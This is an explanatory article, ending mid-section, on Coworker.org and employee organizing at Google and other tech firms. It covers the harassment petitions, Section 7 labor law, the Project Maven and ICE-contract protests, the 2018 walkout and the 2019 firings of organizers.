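# Coworker.org and tech worker organizing at Google and other large technology firms

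## What Coworker.org does and how it came to work with Google employees

Coworker.org is a US nonprofit that hosts workplace petitions and advises the employees who start them, mostly in workplaces without a union. Its best-known users are Starbucks baristas. From about 2017 it also supported employees at Google and other large technology firms, some of whom were protesting their companies' military, surveillance and immigration-enforcement contracts. Employees led those protests, and Coworker.org provided training, advice and a place to post petitions.

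### A petition site with organizers on staff

Jess Kutch and Michelle Miller launched Coworker.org in 2013. Kutch had worked for the Service Employees International Union and for Change.org, a general-purpose petition site. In Michigan Public's *Power Of The Petition*, an October 2020 NPR report, she traced the idea to Wisconsin in 2011, when thousands of people packed the state capitol to oppose Governor Scott Walker's plan to eliminate collective bargaining rights. Many of them did not belong to a union and perhaps never would. Kutch concluded that these people still wanted to bargain with their bosses and needed more help than unions alone could give them.

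Anyone can start a petition on Coworker.org, as on Change.org, but Coworker.org's staff then work on the campaign with the person who started it. Nur, a campaign specialist who later became executive director, told Michigan Public that a petition makes a private demand public, which can embarrass the employer, and helps workers on different shifts and in different stores find each other. Employers don't have to act on a petition. More than 25,000 people signed a petition for Starbucks to allow visible tattoos, and the company changed its dress code. When more than 7,000 people signed one for the grocery chain New Seasons to bring back pandemic bonus pay, the chief executive replied that the company could not sustain it without government support.

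Once a union wins recognition, the employer has a legal duty to bargain with it, and the resulting contract is enforceable. Coworker.org does not bargain with employers. Liz Shuler, then secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, argued against organizing without recognition in a 2019 article that PM Press reposted. She said the law does not protect such workers as it would if they had a recognized union. Federal law does protect some joint action by employees without a union, but it does not require the employer to bargain with them. Kutch treats petitions as practice for people who may later want to form or join a union. Her organization's favorite example is Starbucks, and its *Meeting the Moment* (2023) directly links the tattoo petition there to the later wave of union elections. Years passed between the two, and the link is hard to check.

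In less visible work, Coworker.org's staff also coach organizers, run trainings, write guides and research questions that workers send in. Kutch has called this "no-strings-attached pro bono support". By its own count in *Workers to the Front* (2024), Coworker.org had gathered more than 2 million signatures on thousands of petitions and had 1.1 million members. Tesla had blocked the site on its internal network, according to a 2020 profile excerpted on the press page of the Coworker Solidarity Fund, a sister organization that pays stipends to workers who organize.

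Coworker.org is still active in 2026, with new leaders and a different program. Both founders left at the end of March 2023, and the staff announced then that workers now needed more than "a petition platform or a little bit of coaching", including direct cash. Nur took over in May 2024, after two years of transition, according to *Rising from the Rank-and-File* (2024). The organization still publishes its newsletter. The July 15, 2026 edition, *Starbucks baristas win 700th union election as workers take on corporate bosses* (2026), covers union drives and the harm AI does in workplaces, and ends by inviting readers to start a petition. Part of the organization's work on technology companies now appears to be reporting on other people's campaigns. *Workers are taking on the powerful* (2025) described protests at Microsoft and Google over contracts with Israel without claiming any role for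 Coworker.org.

### Google, 2016 to 2018

Coworker.org began meeting with technology workers in the winter of 2016. Yana Calou, who ran its training, and Michelle Miller described those meetings in early 2019 on the labor-law blog OnLabor. They recalled that Google employees repeatedly assured them that other companies might have a problem, but that Google encouraged its people to speak up.

For nearly a decade, Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who kept Google's systems running, belonged to a select group whom executives invited to pass on employees' concerns. When the company's social network, Google Plus, was new, the group drafted a petition against a rule that users must go by their real names, arguing that it endangered LGBTQ people, among others. Google dropped the rule after long talks, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. But the arrangement depended on trust between employees and executives,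 not a contract, and that trust broke down in 2017.

In August 2017 a memo by James Damore, a Google engineer, leaked to the press. Damore argued that innate differences between the sexes partly explain why so few women work in technology. Google fired him. Some employees who shared his views then stepped up a campaign against colleagues who had spoken in favor of diversity programs. According to a USA Today report that the television station WBIR carried in January 2018, they goaded advocates with innocent-looking questions, reported the angry answers to human resources, and leaked internal conversations to far-right websites. At least three employees had their phone numbers and addresses published (doxing), and a commenter on one far-right blog wrote that people like Fong-Jones, who is transgender, should be thrown off rooftops.

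Google said that it had met with the affected employees and dealt with direct threats. Fong-Jones said she knew of several colleagues whom human resources had never contacted, or had told that nothing could be done. Google told some of the targets that the leaks might themselves be "protected concerted activity", the legal term for joint action by employees over pay or working conditions, which an employer may not punish. The advocates would soon be studying the same law, which in Google's view might protect their harassers.

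In October 2017 Fong-Jones arranged for Coworker.org to give her colleagues a "know your rights" training. Pressure inside the company had not worked, and Google's culture of secrecy had led them to believe that they could not talk to reporters. They learned that they could, but that the law would not protect what they did on Google's internal social networks. Three months later several of them told their stories on the record to *Wired* and then to *USA Today*.

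Coworker.org's influence is clear here because the training corrected the employees' false belief about the law, and they acted on what they learned. A labor lawyer could have told them the same thing in an hour, but apparently none had. Fong-Jones has been careful not to overstate the group's role, saying, "They didn't drive the strategy; they helped us with our existing strategy."

Employees ran the campaign that followed, and Calou and Miller do not claim that Coworker.org had a role in it. The organizers asked for moderation of the internal forums, enforcement of the code of conduct, rules against doxing colleagues, and an explanation of how human resources investigates complaints. They opened a petition in February 2018. By late June, more than 2,600 of Google's 78,000 employees (roughly 3 percent) had signed it, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Google Reins In Workplace Debate*.

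Google published new rules that month. According to 9to5Google, they defined harassment more fully and made doxing punishable by demotion or dismissal. They also made the forums' volunteer moderators responsible for applying a broad standard of "Google Values" and, according to HR Dive, explained how human resources investigates complaints. Google acknowledged in the guidelines, quoted by Gizmodo, that complaints about its forums had increased.

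On paper, the new code meets a good part of the petition's demands, but the organizers did not believe that it "adequately supports employees speaking out about the racism and sexism we face". In USA Today's *Google gets tough on harassment after James Damore firing roils staff*, Fong-Jones granted that there had been progress but worried that the company had not dealt with the systematic targeting of particular groups. Google had also not answered a request for a company-wide discussion. Calou and Miller said more bluntly that Google revised the code but little else changed.

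The organizers had a specific reason to distrust a broad civility rule. In February 2018, four current and former employees told Gizmodo that Google had disciplined them for speaking out internally against racism and sexism, in language the company allegedly considered discriminatory toward white men. The new guidelines included an instruction to "avoid blanket statements about groups or categories of people". Moderators could apply that instruction to Damore's defenders or to their critics, and the petitioners had no say in how they applied it.

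### What Section 7 protects

The October 2017 training was mostly about Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs organizing in most private workplaces. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions and the right to act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". The right to act together applies even if no union exists or is planned, as long as the people are employees under the Act, are acting with or for their coworkers, and aim to improve their situation at work.

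The Act protects many ordinary activities. In a guide for technology workers, Gordon-McKeon lists comparing salaries, petitioning the boss for a raise and publicizing a shared workplace problem on social media. Coworker.org adds speaking to the press about working conditions and asking for a microwave in the break room. If a company punishes an employee for any of this, the employee can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act and can order reinstatement with back pay.

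The Act gives no Section 7 rights to supervisors, government employees, farm and domestic workers, or independent contractors. The exclusion of supervisors matters at a technology company where a senior engineer may also manage a team. Railway and airline workers come under a separate law with its own limits on strikes.

Employees who object to what their company sells may not be legally protected when they protest, because it can be hard to call the protest an effort to improve their working conditions. If a group of engineers walks out to make their employer cancel a drone contract, they are employees acting together, but their pay, hours and safety might be exactly the same after the company cancels. But an engineer who refuses to be assigned to a weapons project is arguably talking about her own job, and a protest against the punishment of a colleague is about working conditions even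 if the colleague's original complaint was about a customer. Whether the same group is protected can therefore change from one demand to another.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of what they say. Damore filed a charge with the NLRB, arguing that his memo was about working conditions. The agency accepted that parts of it were, but found that his use of stereotypes about women was not protected and rejected the claim.

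Legal protection also depended on the medium workers used to organize, and the law on this was changing. According to Calou and Miller, a 2014 NLRB decision called *Purple Communications* protected organizing over company email and message boards. Fong-Jones's colleagues took a more cautious lesson from the training, and it held up better, because the Board overruled the decision in December 2019. Google had filed two briefs asking the Board to reconsider it, the second weeks after the employee walkout of November 2018, which staff had planned on Gmail and Google Docs.

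Rights of this kind depend on the agency that enforces them. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Lynn Rhinehart (2026) argued that President Trump had destroyed the NLRB's independence by firing Board member Gwynne Wilcox and installing appointees ready to weaken workers' rights further. Rhinehart is a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO and writes from the union side, but anyone now relying on a Section 7 charge has to take the change into account.

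### The 2019 walkout guide

Coworker.org's advice is clearest in *So you want to stage a workplace walkout*. It published the guide on September 19, 2019, the day before the first of that month's Global Climate Strikes. Employees at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Facebook had announced that they would take part, to press their companies to change their climate policies.

The guide opens with Section 7 and its exclusions, then warns that a walkout not meant to improve working conditions "would likely fall outside of these protections" and that those who join it risk retaliation. Read literally, the warning covers the climate strike. Coworker.org was helping people do something that, by its own account, the law would probably not protect, and it left the decision to them.

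The guide advises organizers to get enough coworkers on board first, then to arrange the place, permits, a schedule and a plan for bad weather. The third step is deciding whether and how to tell the employer, and the guide sets out the choices without recommending one. Organizers can keep the plan secret or give notice, either during planning or on the morning of the event. To give notice, they can send an open letter with so many signatures that nobody can pick out the leaders, or someone can talk to management.

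Most of the remaining steps concern publicity. Organizers should agree on talking points and choose who will speak before they call local television. Then they should consider banners or matching shirts, invite outside allies (whom they may ask to stay away from reporters), and choose a hashtag. After that, they should repeatedly remind everyone who has promised to come, and meet afterwards to decide what happens next. The last item is an offer of help from Coworker.org's staff.

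The publicity that puts pressure on a company also identifies the workers who walk out. The guide acknowledges this only in a bracketed note on social media, which warns that an employer can later look up who posted about a walkout and retaliate. Cameras and memorable shirts carry the same risk. The law offers some protection to workers who walk out over wages, but the company may be free to fire those who walk out over a contract or a climate policy.

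### Who pays for it

Coworker.org does not charge workers, and much of its funding has come from the Ford Foundation, one of the largest private foundations in the United States. The grants go to the New Venture Fund, a charity that serves as Coworker.org's fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money on its behalf.

In July 2018 the Ford Foundation approved $150,000 for a year of direct assistance to "independent employee networks working in technology companies", including on employees' concerns about the political, economic and cultural power of digital technologies. The grant period began in June 2018, eight months after the training at Google, so the grant did not create the relationship. In September 2020 the foundation approved $2,720,417 for similar work across workplaces and for strengthening the organization itself. It raised this grant by $150,000 in August 2022, to $2,870,417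 for a period ending in July 2024. In December 2022 it added $250,000 to provide "a laboratory for workers" and to expand research on technology. Its latest grant, approved in October 2024 for the same purposes, is $500,000 and runs to March 2027.

The four grants total about $3.8 million, but the group is vulnerable to cuts in this funding. The 2020 grant was worth some $720,000 a year, and the current one is worth about $170,000 a year. A union that loses a foundation's support still has its dues, and its members can vote out leaders who ignore them. The workers who use Coworker.org neither fund it nor elect anyone, so they have no comparable control over which campaigns get staff time or whether the group has any staff. Coworker.org has also received money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and one of the firm's principals is treasurer of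 the Coworker Solidarity Fund.

None of this shows that a funder has steered a campaign. The "laboratory" language in Ford's later grants matches Coworker.org's description of itself in *Who We Are* almost word for word, so it seems more likely that Ford adopted its grantee's plans than that it dictated them.

Coworker.org answers the worry by saying that workers run their own campaigns. Michigan Public described them as "totally in control", and Fong-Jones's account of the Google training supports that. This is a good answer about strategy within a campaign, but the staff choose whom to help in the first place. In *Meeting the Moment*, they announced that the organization would center working-class Black women and people of marginalized genders. They presented this as their own commitment, drawn from years of working with organizers, and mentioned no vote by the membership.

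## The 2018 petition against military AI contracts and the letters at other firms

In late February 2018, word spread among Google employees that the company was supplying artificial intelligence to the Pentagon. At the time, some of their colleagues were collecting signatures against harassment on the company's forums.

### Project Maven and the letter to Sundar Pichai

Project Maven was a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that used machine learning to label objects and people in drone footage for human analysts. Google had an 18-month contract, according to the Associated Press (2018), and provided engineering help as well as open-source software. The first trials used a small surveillance drone. The Pentagon planned to move to the larger Predator and Reaper drones and eventually to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras that can view whole towns. Those plans appear in a letter by academics, which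 the sociologist Antonio Casilli signed and reposted (Casilli (2018), *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*).

Google described the work as "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for a person to review. Many employees thought this distinction was irrelevant if the review could lead to a drone strike. They wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, including those of dozens of senior engineers.

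Much of the letter, which Common Dreams quoted at length, is about reputation. The employees warned that Google would join "the ranks of companies like Palantir, Raytheon, and General Dynamics". They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, because Google had its "Don't Be Evil" motto and could lose the trust of billions of users.

Executives defended the contract for weeks. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, supported it at a staff meeting and later helped host debates with speakers from both sides. By mid-May, staff were still waiting for news of an ethics policy. Nearly 4,000 people, about 5 percent of the workforce, had signed the letter, and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some objected to any military work, and some had wider complaints, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and executives'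 growing secrecy. Estimates of the resignations range from "several" (the Associated Press) to "dozens" in Kelleher (2018), *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Gizmodo's figure is probably the best, because its reporters talked to several of those who quit.

On June 1 Greene told her staff that the contract would expire in 2019 and that Google would not seek another. Six days later Google published *AI at Google*, a statement of seven principles and four kinds of AI it would not build, including weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose goes against human rights. Google also said in the statement that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

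The employees got less than they asked for, because Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its pledge was narrower than a ban on warfare technology. The weapons clause covered only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that sorts drone footage might well fall outside that definition, so it is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Project Maven. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025.

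### The petition on Coworker.org

On April 19, 2018, two weeks after the letter became public, the Tech Workers Coalition launched the petition *Tech should not be in the business of war* on Coworker.org. The coalition is a volunteer network of technology workers and organizers, not a union. It addressed the petition to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. All four looked likely to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, according to Gizmodo's *Tech Workers Ask Google, Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon to Not Pursue Pentagon Contracts*.

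The coalition demanded that Google break its contract and that the other companies stay out of "the business of war". It also called on technology workers to adopt binding ethical standards for the use of AI, but did not say who would write them or what would happen to an engineer who broke them. In practice, "binding" seems to have meant a personal promise never to "just follow orders".

Google said the work was non-offensive, but the organizers replied that their years in the industry had repeatedly shown them the "unintended outcomes of even benignly-designed tech". This is a fair reply to a promise about intentions, but it applies to almost any technology and gives no particular reason to worry about Project Maven. The academics made a more concrete argument in their letter. They predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to cut back human review, and noted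 that the Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones.

The academics' letter, which came out in May with more than 90 signatures according to Stanford CIS, shows the petition's influence most clearly. Both texts refer to "the DoD contracts under consideration by Google" and to a "dangerous alliance" between the industry and the military. Either the academics borrowed the wording or some of the same people worked on both.

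Signing carried some risk, since the law may not protect this kind of protest. The page therefore showed no names until the petition had 100 signatures, and then only first names and last initials, never workplaces. But the coalition told signers that it might contact them "on the basis of your workplace". An Amazon engineer could sign without Amazon finding out, and the coalition could then put her in touch with others there. The coalition was trying to grow inside four companies, so these contacts may have been more useful to it than the number of signatures.

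The petition drew few signatures. It had 10 by early evening on April 19 and 100 by the next afternoon. Signing then slowed, and the total reached 199 by April 30, according to *Tech workers revolt* (Eaves, 2018). On June 1, hours after Greene's announcement, the organizers marked the petition successful with 332 signatures. They claimed the decision as a victory for "employees of the tech industry" and called it "just step one", since Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had promised nothing.

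The internal letter had about twelve times as many signatures as the petition's 332, but only Google employees could sign it. The petition was open to "all supporters", including people at Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, and an unknown number of its signers did not work in technology.

Coworker.org's only documented role was hosting the petition page. Its staff may also have advised the organizers, but neither the petition nor Gizmodo's report on the launch mentions such advice.

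### Other petitions about government work

An earlier petition on the site had drawn far more support. In late 2016 the IBM engineer Daniel Hanley and some colleagues started *IBMers to CEO Ginni Rometty*, after Rometty, IBM's chief executive, wrote an open letter to President-elect Trump. Their first demand was that IBM respect employees' right to refuse work on government contracts that violate civil liberties. The petition had 51 signatures when The Intercept (2016) reported its public launch. By February 2017 it had more than 2,000, and Hanley said that about 1,300 of the signers had identified themselves as IBM employees. IBM had more than 400,000 employees. An IBM spokesperson declined to comment on the petition.

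The IBM organizers had chosen a legally safer approach. They wrote that they were acting "for our mutual aid and protection", which closely follows the language of Section 7, and they listed the demand about contracts with others on severance pay and retirement contributions. The contract demand concerned their own assignments, so it too had a better claim to protection than the 2018 petition, which included nothing about pay or conditions.

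In July 2025 the petition *Call on employers to protect workers and stand against destructive immigration policies* appeared on Coworker.org. It asks US employers to oppose mass deportations but does not ask any company to end a government contract. It went from 10 signatures to 1,000 in under three and a half hours, which suggests that someone sent it to a large mailing list. The Project Maven petition gathered 332 signatures in six weeks, so it probably was not sent to such a list.

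### Letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

Employees at three other companies wrote to their chief executives in June 2018, during the public outcry over the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. The employees objected to contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the police.

About a dozen Microsoft employees drafted the first of these letters and posted it on an internal message board on June 19. It had more than 100 signatures within hours (Frenkel, 2018, *Microsoft Employees Protest Work With ICE, as Tech Industry Mobilizes Over Immigration*). The signers wanted Microsoft to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE, refuse clients who violate international human rights law, and open its government contracts to review.

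Executives replied that evening. A vice president told staff that ICE used Microsoft's cloud for email, calendars and documents, and that the company was not providing it with AI or facial recognition. But Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* pointed to a January blog post in which Microsoft had promoted facial recognition as one of the contract's benefits to the agency. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, called the separations "abhorrent" in an all-staff email and kept the contract. Bach (2018) reports in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* that a source told Gizmodo the signers found this "inadequate".

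In July, Microsoft employees delivered another petition against the contract, this time with more than 300,000 signatures, most of which must have come from outside the company. ThinkProgress reported similar petitions at the consulting firms Deloitte and Accenture. In October 2019, Microsoft employees circulated a letter against an ICE contract held by GitHub, the company's code-hosting subsidiary, according to *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019).

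Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software, to law enforcement. They also asked Amazon to disclose which agencies used its services and to stop hosting Palantir, a data-analysis firm whose software ICE used for deportations. According to Gizmodo, this appeared to be the first time employees had asked a company to remove a customer from its cloud. Removing a customer was a much bigger request than cancelling one project, because it would make Amazon answerable for what its customers do with ordinary computing services.

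More than 500 people eventually signed the letter. Civil rights groups supported them, as did 19 shareholders, who wrote to Bezos the same week. When a reporter asked for comment, Amazon pointed to a blog post it had published before the letter, in which an executive argued that possible misuse was no reason to ban a promising technology (Gray (2018), *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). A year later, Palantir was still on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was saying that governments should decide what counts as acceptable use, according to BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech To The Government*. Employees circulated the letter again that month and met resistance from colleagues, some of whom said they supported ICE's mission. In a later petition, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice put the company's recent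 contracts with ICE and CBP at $64 million.

At Salesforce, a business-software company, more than 650 employees signed the mildest of the three letters. They asked Marc Benioff, the chief executive, to "reexamine" the company's contracts with CBP and to speak out against the agency's practices. Meyer (2018) reported in *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities* that the contracts covered recruiting software and tools for managing border activities. Benioff called the family separations immoral but rejected the request, saying Salesforce's software played no part in them (Fortune, 2018). The company offered $1 million to groups helping the families. HuffPost reported that one of them, RAICES, turned down its $250,000 share because Salesforce would not stop working with CBP. Salesforce later set up an office for the ethical use of technology, which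 it credited to conversations with employees.

Coworker.org seems to have had no part in these letters. Employees who can reach thousands of colleagues on an internal message board have little need for an outside petition site unless their employer closes the board.

### Why Google gave up the contract

Greene gave her own explanation at the June 1 meeting. According to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been "terrible for the company" and that Google would not choose to pursue Project Maven now. This is the best available evidence about the decision, but it comes from three unnamed people who heard her, and "backlash" could mean the letter, the resignations, the news coverage or all of them.

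The Coworker.org petition is the least likely cause of Google's decision not to renew its Pentagon drone AI contract. The petition was small, and Google kept defending the contract for six weeks after the petition appeared. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) linked the decision to protests by Google employees.

News coverage mattered, but it does not fully explain Google's decision. The letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce all reached the national press within days, and those companies kept their contracts. The resignations fit the timing better, since Greene made her announcement less than three weeks after Gizmodo reported them. Google could easily replace a dozen people, so their departure probably mattered mainly as a warning that more might follow.

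The internal letter was the most important factor in Google's decision not to renew the contract. It had about six times as many signatures as the letter at Salesforce, it gave reporters their story, and it showed that thousands of colleagues shared the resigning employees' cause. The letter was not enough by itself, because executives resisted it for two months. Most likely, it made the contract a serious problem inside the company, and the resignations and continuing coverage then made renewal too damaging.

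Google may also have had less to lose than the other companies. It had presented Project Maven as a small deal, and it could decline to renew without breaking a contract or removing a customer from its cloud. But Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that internal emails Gizmodo obtained suggested larger plans. Google may therefore have given up more than it acknowledged.

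Other companies continued to work on Project Maven, including Clarifai, a small AI firm in New York. In January 2019, Liz O'Sullivan wrote to Clarifai's chief executive on behalf of a group of employees. She asked whether the firm's technology would go into weapons and urged him to commit to a set of ethical measures. Maldonado (2019) reported in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* that the chief executive later told a staff meeting that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and that O'Sullivan quit the next day.

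## Retaliation at Google and the fund for tech workers who organize

### The 2018 walkout

The largest protest at Google was about how the company treated its own staff. In late October 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had protected senior executives accused of sexual harassment. Google's board had approved a $90 million payout to one of them, Andy Rubin, despite finding a subordinate's claims against him credible. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, wrote to an internal email list for women and suggested they do something about it. Within days, she and some colleagues had drawn up demands in a shared document. Segarra (2018) reported in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* that more than 20,000 people walked out of Google's offices around the world on November 1.

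Calou and Miller later called the walkout "a marvel of modern workplace organizing". They did not claim that Coworker.org had helped with it.

The protesters made the most progress on forced arbitration, a contract term that stops employees from taking their employer to court. A week after the walkout, Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault, according to Fortune's *Google Ends Forced Arbitration After Employee Walkout* (2018). Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, thought this was far too little and kept campaigning, with help from a lobbying group for plaintiffs' lawyers. In February 2019, Google dropped the requirement for all full-time employees. Gupta was due to appear with members of Congress days later to support a national ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists*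 (2019), so the continued campaign probably mattered as much as the walkout. The change did not cover temporary and contract workers, who made up more than half of Google's workforce, although the protesters had wanted it to.

Google gave less on the other demands. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared them with the company's responses. The organizers wanted a public report on harassment, but Google promised an internal one. It let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources, but nobody could accompany colleagues more than twice a year. It did not respond to the requests for data on pay gaps or for an employee seat on the board.

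In April 2019, Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, another organizer, accused Google of punishing them. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes their internal letter, which ten other employees signed. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half of her team, and that she was later told to go on medical leave although she was not sick. Whittaker wrote that she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google replied that it regularly reorganizes teams and that "there has been no retaliation here".

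Later events give Stapleton's claim some support. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after her lawyer contacted the company. Whittaker's claim is harder to judge because Google had just disbanded its AI ethics council after employees objected to one of its members. That could have given Google either a reason to reorganize or a motive to retaliate. Both women left in June.

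### The dispute over work email

More than a thousand people had joined a company email list to plan the walkout. Colin McMillen, an engineer who took part, said Google employees are spread around the globe and mostly don't have each other's personal addresses. The NLRB's 2014 ruling in *Purple Communications* protected their use of the list outside working time.

In May 2017 and November 2018, Google's lawyers told the NLRB that this ruling "should be overruled". Bloomberg obtained the filings through a public records request, and its story ran in the Los Angeles Times (2019). The walkout's organizers pointed out that Sundar Pichai had just assured all staff of his support. A Google spokeswoman said the company was not lobbying for any change in the rules and had raised the point only as "one of many possible defenses" in a case against it.

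The record mostly supports Google on this. The NLRB's docket for *Google, Inc., a subsidiary of Alphabet, Inc* (2017), which appears to be the same case, shows that the agency issued a complaint on November 15, 2018, and that Google answered it on November 29. The second filing, which Calou and Miller called a brief, was probably this answer. The case had nothing to do with the walkout either. It included an employee whom Google had disciplined in 2015 for comments about diversity. His lawyer said he had dissented from a "very, very left-wing office culture".

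Calou and Miller published Coworker.org's objection on OnLabor, arguing that Google was deliberately confusing harassment with organizing. The NLRB had already separated the two when it rejected James Damore's claim, so Google could punish harassers without taking email away from everyone else. Calou and Miller added that Google's opinion about who may use email and document software carries unusual weight because it sells these tools to other employers. Their first argument is stronger. Google may well have been thinking only of its own defense, but a ruling in its favor would have applied to other employers too.

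The NLRB overruled *Purple Communications* in December 2019, in a case about a casino company, Caesars Entertainment. Google's filings probably made little difference, because the agency had publicly asked in August 2018 whether it should keep the old rule. According to the NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*, employers may now bar staff from using work email for anything but work, as long as they do not single out organizing. The only exception is for workplaces where employees have no other reasonable way to talk to each other during the workday when they are not working. McMillen's point about personal addresses might help Google employees claim that exception, but an employer would reply that they have phones. The NLRB later applied the new rule in favor of T-Mobile, which had barred call-center staff from discussing union organizing over company email, SHRM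 reported.

### The dismissals of November 2019

By late 2019 Google had ended its freewheeling weekly staff meetings, restricted which internal documents employees could open, and discouraged political discussion at work. It had also hired IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on keeping unions out. On November 25 it fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019, *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint*). Duke, Rivers and Waldman had organized against Google's work for Customs and Border Protection, which was testing a Google cloud product. Berland had protested against YouTube's handling of hate speech.

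Google told all staff that the four had systematically searched for other people's documents and distributed them, even after being reminded of the rules. Its memo, printed in full in *Google Fires 4 Employees for Violating Data Security* (De Vynck, Bergen and Gallagher, 2019), gave the most space to one person's use of colleagues' calendars. Google said this person had set up alerts that disclosed medical appointments and family activities, that screenshots of some calendars later ended up outside the company, and that many of those colleagues reported feeling scared or unsafe.

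Berland later testified that he had followed certain calendars to find out how the anti-union consultants were involved in the company's censorship of internal criticism. His colleagues could reasonably object to that, whatever his motive. But the legality of the firings also depends on whether Google applied its rules evenly. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, said that if Google had not fired other people for the same conduct, it would probably have to rehire the four and pay their lost wages.

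In December Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. She had used one of Google's security tools to create a browser pop-up that correctly told colleagues, "Googlers have the right to participate in protected concerted activities." The pop-up appeared when they visited Google's community guidelines and some other pages, according to JURIST's *US labor board files complaint against Google for acting against employees* (2020). Google said that people in these cases had abused privileged access to its security tools or to colleagues' calendars.

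A year later the NLRB's regional office issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally firing Berland and Spiers and of spying on organizers, according to *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges* (Abril, 2020). The agency at first dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman, and took them up only after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland and Spiers, both engineers, had been looking into anti-union consultants or telling colleagues about labor law, while the other three had protested against a customer. This difference fits Section 7's distinction between working conditions and what a company sells, although the agency may have had other reasons for treating the claims differently.

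At the trial, which began in August 2021, a lawyer for Google argued that employees have no right to protest against the company's clients. No judge ruled on the argument. *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021) reported that Berland had already settled privately in July. The other four settled in March 2022, along with two engineers whom Google had allegedly questioned and disciplined unlawfully. *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (O’Brien, 2022) reported that the terms were secret. None of the four got their jobs back.

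The settlement also kept most of Google's documents about IRI private, but a judge had already described some of them. Google's director of employment law had called the company's campaign, Project Vivian, an effort to engage employees and "convince them that unions suck", according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. Google said it had decided not to use the consultants' materials or ideas.

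Spiers told Vice that this was "about as much a victory as can be had through the NLRB" and that "there is no real recourse". Both remarks are fair, because the NLRB cannot add punitive damages to reinstatement and back pay, and appeals can take years. Back pay for five engineers is not much of a deterrent to a company of Google's size.

### The petition against retaliation

Coworker.org had no documented part in the labor board case, but it hosted a petition to Pichai titled *Hey Google: Stop Retaliation and Scare Tactics Against Workers*. The petition mentions the November dismissals, so it was written after them. It also discusses Stapleton and Whittaker, Chelsey Glasson, who said that Google retaliated against her for reporting pregnancy discrimination, and two contract workers who lost their jobs at Google in Britain after protesting about their conditions.

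The petition's weakness is that it asks Google for nothing specific, such as reinstating anyone or creating a new complaints process. It only asks people to sign to show that they support these workers and will not tolerate such behavior. It also calls the 2018 walkout "the Women's March", which suggests that its author was not one of the organizers. The page shows only that the petition reached 100 signatures, not the exact total, and there is no sign that Google responded.

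### From strike pledges to a fund

Coworker.org's more lasting contribution was to help set up a fund for workers who organize. The idea came from Liz Fong-Jones, the engineer who had arranged the "know your rights" training in 2017. In late November 2018, after new press reports about Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, 36 employees signed a public letter against it (Morris, 2018, *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China*). Two days later, Fong-Jones asked colleagues on Twitter to consider a strike fund. She was especially concerned about those on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay in the country to a job.

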